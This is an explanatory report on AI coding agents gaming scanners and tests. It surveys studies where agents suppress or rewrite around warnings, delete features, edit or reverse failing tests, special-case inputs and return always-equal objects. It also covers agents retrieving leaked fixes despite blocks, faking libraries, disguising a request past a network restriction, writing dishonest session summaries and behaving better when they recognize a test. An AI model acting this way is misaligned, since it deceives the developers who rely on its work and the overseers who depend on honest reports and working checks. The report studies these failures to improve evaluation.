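Suppose a program has ten flaws and the scanner can detect three of them. The report will be clean if the author repairs all three, which leaves seven flaws, or if the author makes the three warnings disappear without repairing anything, which leaves all ten.

The same reasoning shows how much a clean report should raise confidence in a change. Suppose 10 of 100 changes contain one vulnerability each, and a scanner finds between 20% and 53% of vulnerabilities, as the individual tools did in the study by Lipp and colleagues. Properly repairing whatever it finds leaves between 5 and 8 of the changes vulnerable. All 100 reports are now clean, and the chance that any given change is vulnerable has dropped from 10% to between 5% and 8%. With a detection rate of 4.5%, as for the Java bugs, it would drop only to about 9.6%. Hiding the warnings instead of repairing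 the code would leave it at 10%.

The repairs account for the whole improvement in the code. A final report that is always clean adds no information, just like visible tests that an agent reruns until they pass. The first scan may be more informative, because a change that started with many real warnings probably came from an author who made other mistakes, including some that the scanner cannot detect. A team that looks only at the final report misses this clue.

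### Suppressed warnings

The simplest way to hide a warning is to suppress it. In SonarQube, a widely used scanner, a programmer can add the comment `//NOSONAR` to a line of Java to silence every warning about that line. An annotation can instead silence one rule throughout a function or class. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) points out that such an annotation can also silence warnings about code added later. The report can then be clean despite a new flaw, because someone suppressed the rule for different code years earlier.

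Liargkovas and colleagues found that false alarms, which often justify suppressing a warning, explained only a minor share of the suppressions they examined. They searched 1,425 Java projects that used FindBugs or SpotBugs and found suppressions of specific warnings in the settings files of 168 and in the code of 91. Since some projects may have had both, between 12% and 18% of the projects suppressed something in these ways. The researchers then read samples of several hundred suppressions and the surrounding code. Many left poor code that somebody would have to clean up later, and others came from wrong assumptions or misleading advice from the tool.

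In the Microsoft survey, 46% of developers said that they suppressed warnings. The two figures do not conflict, because this one counts developers rather than projects and includes other methods, such as hiding warnings that were already present in an earlier version of the code.

Some suppressions do nothing when a programmer adds them, and others hide more than the programmer intended. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends making developers aware of both problems. Microsoft (2025) has changed its C++ scanner so that teams can track suppressions and the reasons for them. A written reason helps a reviewer only if it is true, and agents can write long defenses of bad workarounds, as they did during the Bun rewrite.

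### Agents that have to reach zero warnings

A person can ignore a warning that is only advice. An agent that has to reach zero warnings must make each one disappear. For the `strcpy` warning it has several options:

- **Repair:** check the length of the name before copying it.
- **Rewriting:** replace `strcpy` with a loop that copies one character at a time, still without checking the length. A rule that looks for `strcpy` no longer matches, but the flaw is the same.
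- **Suppression:** tell the scanner to skip the line.
- **Removal:** delete the feature that stores the name.

This suggests that a clean report may give less assurance when an agent had to clear warnings to get it than when the code was clean on the first scan. But requiring zero warnings might also help teams find more faults. Agents don't get tired of reading warnings, so a team could turn on noisier rules than people would tolerate. Which effect is larger depends on how often agents clear warnings by fixing the code.

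CodeCureAgent is a more hopeful case. One part of the system decides whether a SonarQube warning is a real problem, and another part then repairs the code or suppresses the warning. Its instructions favor suppressing a warning on a single line over suppressing it for a whole class. It produced plausible fixes for 96.8% of warnings and was correct end to end in 86.3% of cases, which suggests that roughly one warning in ten got a result that looked acceptable but was wrong. *WhatsCode* (2025) describes a similar system for clearing warnings at WhatsApp, which gives the model only the 10 to 20 lines before and after each problem. People review the changes before they are merged, which matters because a model with so little context may not see what else depends on the code.

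Wynter's experiment comes closest to testing the hypothesis. Three of Anthropic's models worked on the 25 defective changes, five times each. In one version, the agent had to fix CodeAssure's findings, which gave the location of each violation and what the repair should achieve. Wynter's team then used a separate program to check whether the defect was gone, and later checked whether the code compiled and kept its feature.

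Many agents got rid of the problem by deleting the new feature. CodeAssure normally reports this as another problem, so Wynter ran the experiment with and without that deletion check.

| Out of 125 runs per model | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion check: defect gone | 108 | 121 | 125 |
| Of these, compiled and kept the feature | 67 (62%) | 87 (72%) | 106 (85%) |
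| With deletion check: defect gone | 114 | 120 | 125 |
| Of these, compiled and kept the feature | 86 (75%) | 113 (94%) | 116 (93%) |

Without the deletion check, between 15% and 38% of the runs that removed the defect did so without a sound repair. An ordinary gate would catch some of these failures. The agents had no compiler, and some of their repairs did not compile, which any team would notice. A deleted feature is also easy to spot if a test or a person looks for it.

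The deletion check looks for missing or empty files, so agents could still get past it by deleting only part of a file. In some of the Python runs, agents kept the file but deleted a validator inside it, the code that checks incoming data, even though the change was supposed to add that validator. Eight such runs passed the check.

Agents sometimes delete features even without a scanner warning. When Wynter asked them to review the changes and fix any problems without help from a checker, Fable, the largest model, removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs. With CodeAssure's findings and the deletion check, it did so in none. A scanner can therefore make agents' work much better overall, as it did here for all three models, even if its final clean report is imperfect evidence.

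One of the planted defects closely resembles the case of the ten flaws. A change had broken four calls to a function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku repaired that call and stopped, which left three calls broken and no findings in the report. Without the checker, it had repaired all four every time. Sonnet and Fable changed the function itself, which fixed all four calls whether or not they had the findings. Wynter's company has since changed the checker to report every broken call. On five changes with no defect, agents with CodeAssure made no edits, while agents working alone usually edited the code. This saved unnecessary work, although the two groups also had different instructions. But an agent can also stop looking for faults after a clean report when some remain.

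The experiment does not show how often agents suppress warnings or rewrite code to avoid a rule. The agents could not edit the project's rule files, and Wynter did not count suppressions in the code. Training could make either habit more common. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* mentions REAL, a system that trains models with feedback from program analysis and unit tests. If a model gets the same reward for fixing a defect as for rewriting the code so that the analysis no longer detects it, training favors the fix only where the tests distinguish between the two.

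### Code that passes both gates and is still insecure

Functional tests mostly use a program as its developers intended. A test that stores the name "Maria" passes whether or not the program checks the length of names. If the agent has also replaced `strcpy` with its own loop that copies without checking length, the scanner may report nothing, in which case the change passes both gates with the vulnerability intact. GenProg's libtiff patch that reopened a security hole also passed its tests.

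Code that passes both its tests and a scanner still needs to be read. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) used the projects' own test suites and the Clang static analyzer, a scanner, to check code written by language models. Two doctoral students also read the code, because some of it had passed all the tests without containing the requested fix or feature, mostly where nobody had added a test for it. The study looked at whether the code did its job. Reading for security is harder, because the reader has to think of inputs that the code's author did not.

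Running attacks that exploit a known weakness is a more reliable way to measure how much vulnerable code gets through than using a second scanner. A second scanner is a poor measure because it may have the same blind spots as the first. A researcher would run the attacks only on code that passed both the tests and the scanner, then report the share of that code in which an attack succeeded. That share would be a minimum, since nobody can try every attack.

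### An experiment on scanner pressure

Testing the hypothesis requires comparing agents that receive the same warnings under different rules. One group would get the warnings only as advice. A second group could not finish until the scanner reported nothing. A third would have the same requirement but could not add suppressions without approval. The tasks would include flaws the scanner can detect, flaws it cannot, and some false alarms. The false alarms are included because an agent that has to clear one must either suppress it or change correct code.

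People who did not know which group a change came from would classify each vanished warning as a repair, a rewrite that kept the flaw, a justified or unjustified suppression, or a removed feature. If 10% of warnings vanished without a repair in the first group and 20% in the second, about 200 real warnings per group would usually be enough to detect the difference, though more would be needed if many came from the same task. The researchers would then run working attacks on all the finished code. If the second group's code had fewer warnings but just as many successful attacks, the requirement to reach zero would have improved the scanner report without making the code safer.

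## How often agents change the tests, write code for them alone or look up the answer

A gate can record the same pass whether the agent repaired the code, rewrote a test or copied the original developers' fix. To tell these apart, researchers review what the agent did, set tasks that nobody can pass honestly, or block a shortcut and measure how far the score falls.

Hamin and Edelman took the first approach in late 2025 at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They used an AI tool to search the center's records of past evaluations for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a flaw in how a task was built so that the result no longer measures what it should. They distinguish "solution contamination", which is answer retrieval, from "grader gaming", which includes special-casing and test tampering. In 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified records, agents passed by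 finding newer versions of the code, and in 0.2% they passed by disabling assertions. In 4.8% of the records from an internal set of security tasks, an agent succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

These figures are lower bounds. CAISI warns that spot checks may not catch behavior this rare. If 0.3% of runs contain cheating, someone who reads 100 of them has about a one-in-four chance of seeing at least one case.

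### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks that they could not pass honestly. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests for tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, so that the tests contradicted the written task. Agents were told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the instructions in some way, so the researchers did not need to judge each run.

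They altered the tests in two ways, which the leap-year function can illustrate:

- **One-off:** one test gets a wrong expected result. If the test for 1900 expects true, a function can pass every test, but only by giving the wrong answer for 1900.
- **Conflicting:** the original test stays, and a copy of it expects a different result. The tests now require 1900 to be a leap year and not to be one, which no ordinary function can satisfy.

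For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test suite on the developers' fix and on the unfixed code. If either passed, they discarded the task, which removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run this check for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten tries, with feedback on which tests had failed. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and OpenAI's o3 39%. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Those problems fit in a single file, and the agents worked on them without tools, so they had fewer ways to get around a test.

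Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of behavior in the passing runs:

- The agent edited the tests.
- It special-cased the tested inputs.
- It made the program return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.
- It kept a hidden count of calls so that the same input could produce different answers.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of passes by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, each in more than 14% of cases. These shares are approximate because another model, Claude Opus 4, classified the cases.

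The code can be right even when the agent has tampered with a test, as in the Gemini run described earlier. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 repaired a function in scikit-learn, then found that a test still failed. It worked out that the test was wrong, reversed the assertion, and reported the change in its final summary. It had disobeyed two instructions, but the repair was good. In another run, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make Django prefer new names for two database settings over the old ones. It first did this correctly, but when the altered test failed, it reversed the order of preference and justified the change as backward compatibility. That code was wrong, and the explanation was plausible enough to fool an AI monitor. The rates in *ImpossibleBench* count both runs equally, so they measure how often agents break the rules to pass, not how often they deliver faulty code.

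Small changes to the instructions had large effects on pass rates for the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85% of these tasks when the instructions only told them to implement the specification and not to modify the tests. When the strictest version also told them to stop if a test was flawed and not to shape the code around it, GPT-5's pass rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

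Letting the agents formally hand the task back to a person worked better on SWE-bench. It cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's fell much less. The OpenAI models may therefore have done much of this because they were sent back to try again and had no accepted way to give up.

### What developers and testers report about newer models

All the models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025 or earlier, and its rates no longer describe the best agents. Anthropic has since run its own impossible coding problems. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these results:

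| Model | No special instruction | Instruction against reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The problems differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so comparing the two sets of rates would be misleading. In Anthropic's test, the newer model broke the rules less often and responded better to the instruction, but it still broke them in a fifth of cases. *Reward Hacking*, from the same set of notes on the card, also lists deleting failing tests among the "overeager" behaviors Anthropic observed.

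An agent that cannot pass the tests can also misreport what happened. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarized Anthropic's June 2026 card, describes a test in which a model must summarize a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. This large improvement matters directly to teams because a person who knows that a test failed can act on it.

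The newest Claude model is harder to assess. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a couple of days of tests on Claude Fable 5.2 and calls the results very tentative. The tests used "honeypots", tasks with a deliberate opening for cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall, and the model with the next lowest rate, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. In one honeypot, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but this fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

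At first, peralice took some of the cheating for grader mistakes because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the code differed from the ones Fable 5.2 claimed to have used, by enough to change what the solution did.

In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports giving models difficult or impossible tasks and checking whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. It says GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Staying within limits is related to gaming tests but is not the same behavior, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

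The evidence on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is less favorable. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a news report that OpenAI's own tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures, but notes that the headline gives no baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns users about reward hacking and finds the model very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but it is consistent with the reported finding.

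### Looking up the original fix

Poolside, which develops coding models, found that its model Laguna M.1 was looking up answers after one of its scores looked too good. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, reports that the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. The SWE-bench Pro score rose because each task came with the project's full history, including changes made after the bug was reported, and the agent was finding the fix there.

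Poolside removed the later history, but the agent then looked for the fix on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives and package registries, which hold published versions of programs. Not every attempt succeeded. Adams and colleagues found similar behavior in other developers' agents.

Cursor, which sells a coding tool and develops its own model for it, measured this more systematically in 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an AI auditor that read all 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the patch had passed. It concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. Of all 731 runs, 57% found the fix on the public web and 9% found it in the project's history.

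Jain then repeated the tests with the history sealed and internet access limited to package registries.

| Model | Benchmark | Open | Sealed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
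| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro. On the Multilingual tasks, Cursor's model scored higher than Opus 4.6 when the models had open web access but lower when they couldn't access the answers, so looking up answers can change which model looks better.

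Cursor has a commercial interest in how people compare coding models, and Jain's article recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. But the score of Cursor's own model fell the most on SWE-bench Pro, which the company would not have wanted. A larger concern is that the 63% rests on an AI auditor's judgment, and Jain gives no error rate for the auditor. The fall in scores does not depend on the auditor, though part of it may come from losing ordinary uses of the web, such as reading documentation. Some of the leakage was also specific to Cursor's copies of the tasks, which predated a change that removed later history from SWE-bench. The rates also depend on the prompt, since attempts became more common when it told the model to keep working without stopping.

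Retrieved fixes account for 63% of Opus 4.8's score of 87.1%, or about 55 points, but sealing the tasks lowered its score by only 14 points. So for about three quarters of the tasks where it looked up the published fix, the model could apparently have succeeded without it.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar proportion in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A frontier model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of those (68%) when they blocked GitHub. They also describe SWE-Bench Pro Verified (2026), a separate corrected benchmark. When its researchers blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Because results vary from run to run, the 15 roughly indicate how many of the 186 were due to chance. The net loss was 171 passes, compared with about 103 for Opus 4.8 and 151 for Composer in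 Cursor's tests. The academic and industry setups differed, but in both, open access had substantially raised scores on this benchmark.

### Repairing the benchmark

SWE-Bench Pro V2 also shows that some agents had a reason to look for the answer. Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, had 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing tasks that AI auditors had flagged. After this and a final review of the whole set, they repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks. For 141 of these, the main problem was that the tests required something the instructions did not mention. In one, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions led agents to report one of them as "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No setup had solved the task until the engineers added the naming rule to the instructions, and then all five systems passed.

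An agent facing such a task can do what it was asked and still fail, unless it guesses the missing detail or finds the original fix. Part of the drop that Cursor measured may therefore come from faulty tasks that the agent had passed only because it found a leaked answer. The 73.0% score would then understate what Opus 4.8 can do by itself, and the 87.1% score overstates it.

In the repaired version, agents could connect only to the AI model that runs them, and each patch was graded in a fresh copy of the project. Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, so the strongest current models rarely need to retrieve anything to pass these tasks. When Dan and colleagues left the internet open, 32 of Opus 5's 642 runs contacted a site that hosts code, and 25 downloaded the project they were working on. These rates are far below the 57% that Cursor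 reported for Opus 4.8, but the tasks and setups were different, and contacting a site doesn't necessarily mean copying a fix from it.

Blocking internet access led to a few false passes of another kind. When an agent could not download a library its code needed, it sometimes made a fake one outside its patch, so the tests passed in its own workspace but failed in the fresh copy. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 3 tasks, and Opus 5 and a model called Inkling also did it. These cases are rare, but they are more worrying for a merge gate than a copied fix because the delivered code would not have worked. Gemini also once disguised a request to an outside server as permitted traffic, but the system refused it.

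Restricting internet access doesn't stop a model from using what it remembers from training. To measure this, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) withheld the code and gave models the description of each SWE-bench Verified task in pieces, from general to specific. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it could recall details of the patch or the tests. The 65% includes cases where a model named only the right file or function. A model that knows a popular project well might infer that from the description, so the 18% is better evidence of memorized answers.

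### When looking up a fix is part of the job

For a team that only wants working code, a published fix that suits its version of the software is as acceptable as the library's leap-year function in the first section. It may well be safer than a new patch, because a faithful copy would mostly avoid the kinds of false pass that Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found.

One case from Poolside is harder to classify. An agent had to write a program that renders a realistic image, and it found a small, well-known program for a similar problem on the website of that program's creator. The agent used the program for ideas but did not copy it outright. Adams and colleagues consider relating a new problem to a solved one an important engineering skill, and they do not dismiss it as cheating. They also see a reason not to block GitHub completely, since an agent can legitimately read the source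 code of libraries that a project uses.

Retrieval does more harm to benchmark scores. A team with private code has no published fix for its agent to find, so Opus 4.8's sealed score is its better guide, even with the faulty tasks. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) recommends something similar for project history and treats scores from cleaned copies of SWE-bench Pro as the better estimate of repair ability.

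Looking for answers can also lead to special-casing. In Cursor's audit, one agent searching for a fix found the hidden test files instead and wrote the exact error message they expected into its code. A team that lets its agents search freely should keep the tests that decide whether code is accepted where the agents cannot find them. Telling agents not to copy solutions also helps, though in Poolside's most affected model it reduced the behavior without eliminating it.

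### From impossible tasks to ordinary work

A rate from impossible tasks answers a conditional question, which is how often an agent breaks the rules when it has no honest way to pass. On ordinary work, most tasks have one. Let h be the share of tasks that the agent can pass honestly, and g the chance that it games the tests when it cannot. If it never games a test that it could pass honestly, then

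share of passes that are gamed = (1 − h)g / [h + (1 − h)g]

Suppose g is 40%. An agent that can honestly pass 90 of 100 tasks games 4 of the other 10, so about 4% of its passes are gamed (4 of 94). If it can honestly pass only 60, it games 16 of the other 40, and about 21% of its passes are gamed (16 of 76). An agent that often games impossible tasks may therefore do little harm on easy work, but would need much closer checking on work beyond its ability.

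The value of g could also differ on ordinary tasks. An agent stuck on a hard but fair task may keep trying because it has no evidence that the tests are wrong. In *ImpossibleBench*, the agents often had such evidence, and some may have taken the altered test as a newer statement of what the user wanted. That would be a reasonable guess in many real projects, because tests are sometimes more up to date than the description. But outright contradictions between the two seem fairly rare. Dan and colleagues found them to be the main problem in 15 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, or 2%. Unstated requirements were much more common, but an agent can satisfy those without disobeying its instructions.

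The Cursor and Scale AI results show that agents look up answers even when they are not stuck, perhaps because it is quicker. It is less clear whether they also change the tests or write code for the tests alone when they are not stuck, since on an easy task either can take as much effort as a real solution.

Measured rates may also be too low because models can recognize a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's analysis of the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the analysis linked recognizing a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way this changes the model's behavior, or by how much. If Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7% in peralice's honeypot is typical,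 the rate in real work could be several times the rate in a test the model recognizes. One honeypot is too little evidence to correct other figures by that factor.

Evidence from ordinary development is more limited and mainly covers open tampering with tests. As described earlier, agent-supported Java pull requests had lower odds of deleted tests, and the study of four coding agents found no added skip markers. These results suggest that open tampering is uncommon. Neither study looked for special-casing, which leaves the test files untouched and can look like a normal fix.

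## Whether more attempts, training and capability weaken a passed test

An agent may pass a test on its first attempt or its fiftieth, and its developer may have trained it on sound tests or weak ones. Goodhart's law suggests that these differences matter. The law, as usually stated today, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975.

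Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally defined reward hacking in 2022. Under their definition, a proxy, such as the share of tests passed, is hackable if one way of behaving scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective. They proved that almost every proxy is hackable if the agent can choose from all possible ways of behaving.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a C compiler, and a search program kept whichever version passed the most visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program instead chose a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

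The definition requires only that such a pair of versions exists. How much less assurance a passed test gives in practice depends on how often agents end up with the worse version.

### Retries on easy and hard tasks

Retries can make a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct, even if the agent never looks at the tests. Suppose a team has 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones. Each attempt has an 80% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 1% chance on a hard one. All correct attempts pass the tests, and so do 5% of wrong ones.

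With one attempt per task, 400 correct solutions to easy tasks pass, along with 5 of the 100 wrong ones. On the hard tasks, 5 correct solutions pass, along with about 25 of the 495 wrong ones. In total, about 435 solutions pass, and 405 of them (93%) are correct.

Now suppose the agent can make up to 50 attempts at each task and stops at the first pass:

- **Easy tasks:** an attempt passes 81% of the time (80% plus 5% of the remaining 20%), so practically all 500 tasks pass. The share of these passes that are correct is 80/81, or about 494.
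- **Hard tasks:** an attempt passes only 5.95% of the time (1% plus 5% of the remaining 99%). But the chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.9405⁵⁰, or about 4.7%, so about 477 tasks pass. The share of these that are correct is 1/5.95, or about 80.

In total, 574 of 977 passing solutions are correct, or 59%.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks that pass | Correct | Wrong | Share of passes that are correct |
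|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 405 | 30 | 93% |
| 3 | 581 | 505 | 76 | 87% |
| 50 | 977 | 574 | 403 | 59% |

In this example, a passing solution is 99% likely to be correct on an easy task and 17% likely on a hard one, however many attempts the agent makes. Easy tasks pass early, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks and are less likely to be correct. A solution that passes on the first attempt is 93% likely to be correct, compared with 46% for one that first passes on the third attempt and 19% on the fifth. A team that records the number of attempts can therefore judge better how likely a passing solution is to be correct. Raising the limit from 3 attempts to 50 adds 69 correct solutions and 327 wrong ones.

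In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the general argument with a similar model of easy and hard tasks. They also tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The original tests were the gate, and a much larger set checked whether the accepted code was right. When they counted an accepted wrong solution as a loss four times the gain from a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if attempts cost nothing. The share of wrong passes rose steeply with more attempts for some models and slowly for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

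Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, has since extended this work with an exact formula. Let s be the chance that an attempt at a given task passes, and a the chance that it is correct and passes. The chance of ending up with a correct solution after N attempts is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The ratio a/s is the share of passes that are correct, and it does not depend on the number of attempts. For the hard tasks above, this share is 0.01/0.0595, or 17%.

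Splitting tasks into easy and hard is a simplification, but real tasks do vary this much. Iyengar describes a model that succeeded in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), also on mathematics, people rechecked accepted answers and found more wrong ones among problems that had taken more attempts.

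### When the agent learns from the test results

The 5% in this example is for an agent that learns nothing from the tests. An agent that reads a failed test may learn what the user wanted, which makes its next attempt more likely to be correct. It may also learn what the test checks, which makes a wrong attempt more likely to pass.

More attempts with feedback can make a pass stronger or weaker evidence that the code is correct, depending on what the agent learns. Suppose that without feedback, 1% of attempts at a hard task are correct, correct attempts always pass, and 5% of wrong attempts pass. Then 17% of passes are correct. If feedback raises the chance of a correct attempt to 20%, that share rises to 83%. If feedback instead raises the chance that a wrong attempt passes to 50%, the share falls to 2%. If it does both, the share is 33%, which is better than without feedback.

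Once an agent has found an exploit, its later attempts are no longer independent of one another. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often needed several games to find an exploit, then reused it in almost every later game.

The refinement experiment mentioned in the first section comes from *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025). It used TDD-Bench Verified, which has 449 tasks drawn from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, the same model wrote a patch and a test to reproduce the issue. If the patch failed the test, the model saw the test and the error output and could revise either the patch or the test, up to 15 times. The patch counted as correct if it passed the developers' own tests, which the model never saw.

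| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed withheld tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Further patches that passed after refinement | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed withheld tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| All passing patches | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed withheld tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

One task was to make Django's admin pages show stored data as JSON, a standard text format, instead of in Python's notation. After refinement, the patch converted the data properly but showed an empty-value marker if the conversion failed. The generated test contained only data that could be converted. A withheld test also included data that could not be converted, which the page had to show anyway to pass.

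For Claude, refinement produced correct patches for 8 tasks, but the net gain was 5 because one of the 8 already had a correct patch and refinement broke correct patches for two others.

The refined patches may have failed so often because the model fitted its code to the test. These were also the tasks where the first patch had failed, so they were probably harder, as in the arithmetic above. Ahmed and colleagues tried hiding the test and telling Claude only whether its patch had passed. Of the 14 patches that then passed, eight (57%) still failed the withheld tests. If reading the test were the main cause, hiding it should have helped more, although 14 patches are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Some of the generated tests may also have been wrong. Wu and colleagues caution that the experiment does not show that every kind of test-guided refinement makes repairs worse.

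Better tests made a larger difference. When the models could see the developers' tests for the issue while refining their patches, only 13 of Claude's 223 passing patches (5.8%) and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%) broke behavior covered by the projects' older tests. These figures make the patches look somewhat better than they were, because no unseen tests of the new behavior remained to reveal special-casing.

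### Larger programs and longer searches

The SWE-bench patches change a small part of an existing program. In SpecBench, agents build whole systems from a written specification. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

Each visible test checks one feature, while the held-out tests check combinations of features, which the specification also requires to work. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. An agent that passes all the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 40 points.

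Across about 2,000 runs, every model came close to passing all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. Size only roughly predicts the gap, because the fitted trend explains about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

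Zhao and colleagues ran the agents with three search methods: refining one version repeatedly, doing the same but keeping the best version so far, and branching out from promising versions. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three. As the searches went on, the typical gap stayed above zero and the worst gaps often grew.

In an earlier version of the same study, agents optimized the speed of small GPU programs instead of passed tests. The researchers then checked whether real training jobs that used those programs also ran faster. Between 10 and 100 steps of search, the gap between success at speeding up the programs and success at speeding up the jobs widened from 26 to 58 points. The agents kept improving the program speeds they could see, but more and more of these improvements made no difference to the real jobs.

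### Whether the gap measures gaming or inability

The difference could be large even if the agent did not game the visible tests, because combined features are harder to build than single ones. Calling it a reward hacking gap therefore assumes gaming that may not have happened. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, as they would if inability caused the gaps.

Several other results in the study support this objection. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits like the compiler table were rare. Agents much more often built features that worked separately but could not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table.

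The researchers also added combined tests to the visible set. This should have closed the gap if agents had ignored combinations only because no visible test covered them. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Agents seem to have lacked the incentive to handle combinations on some tasks and the ability to do so on others.

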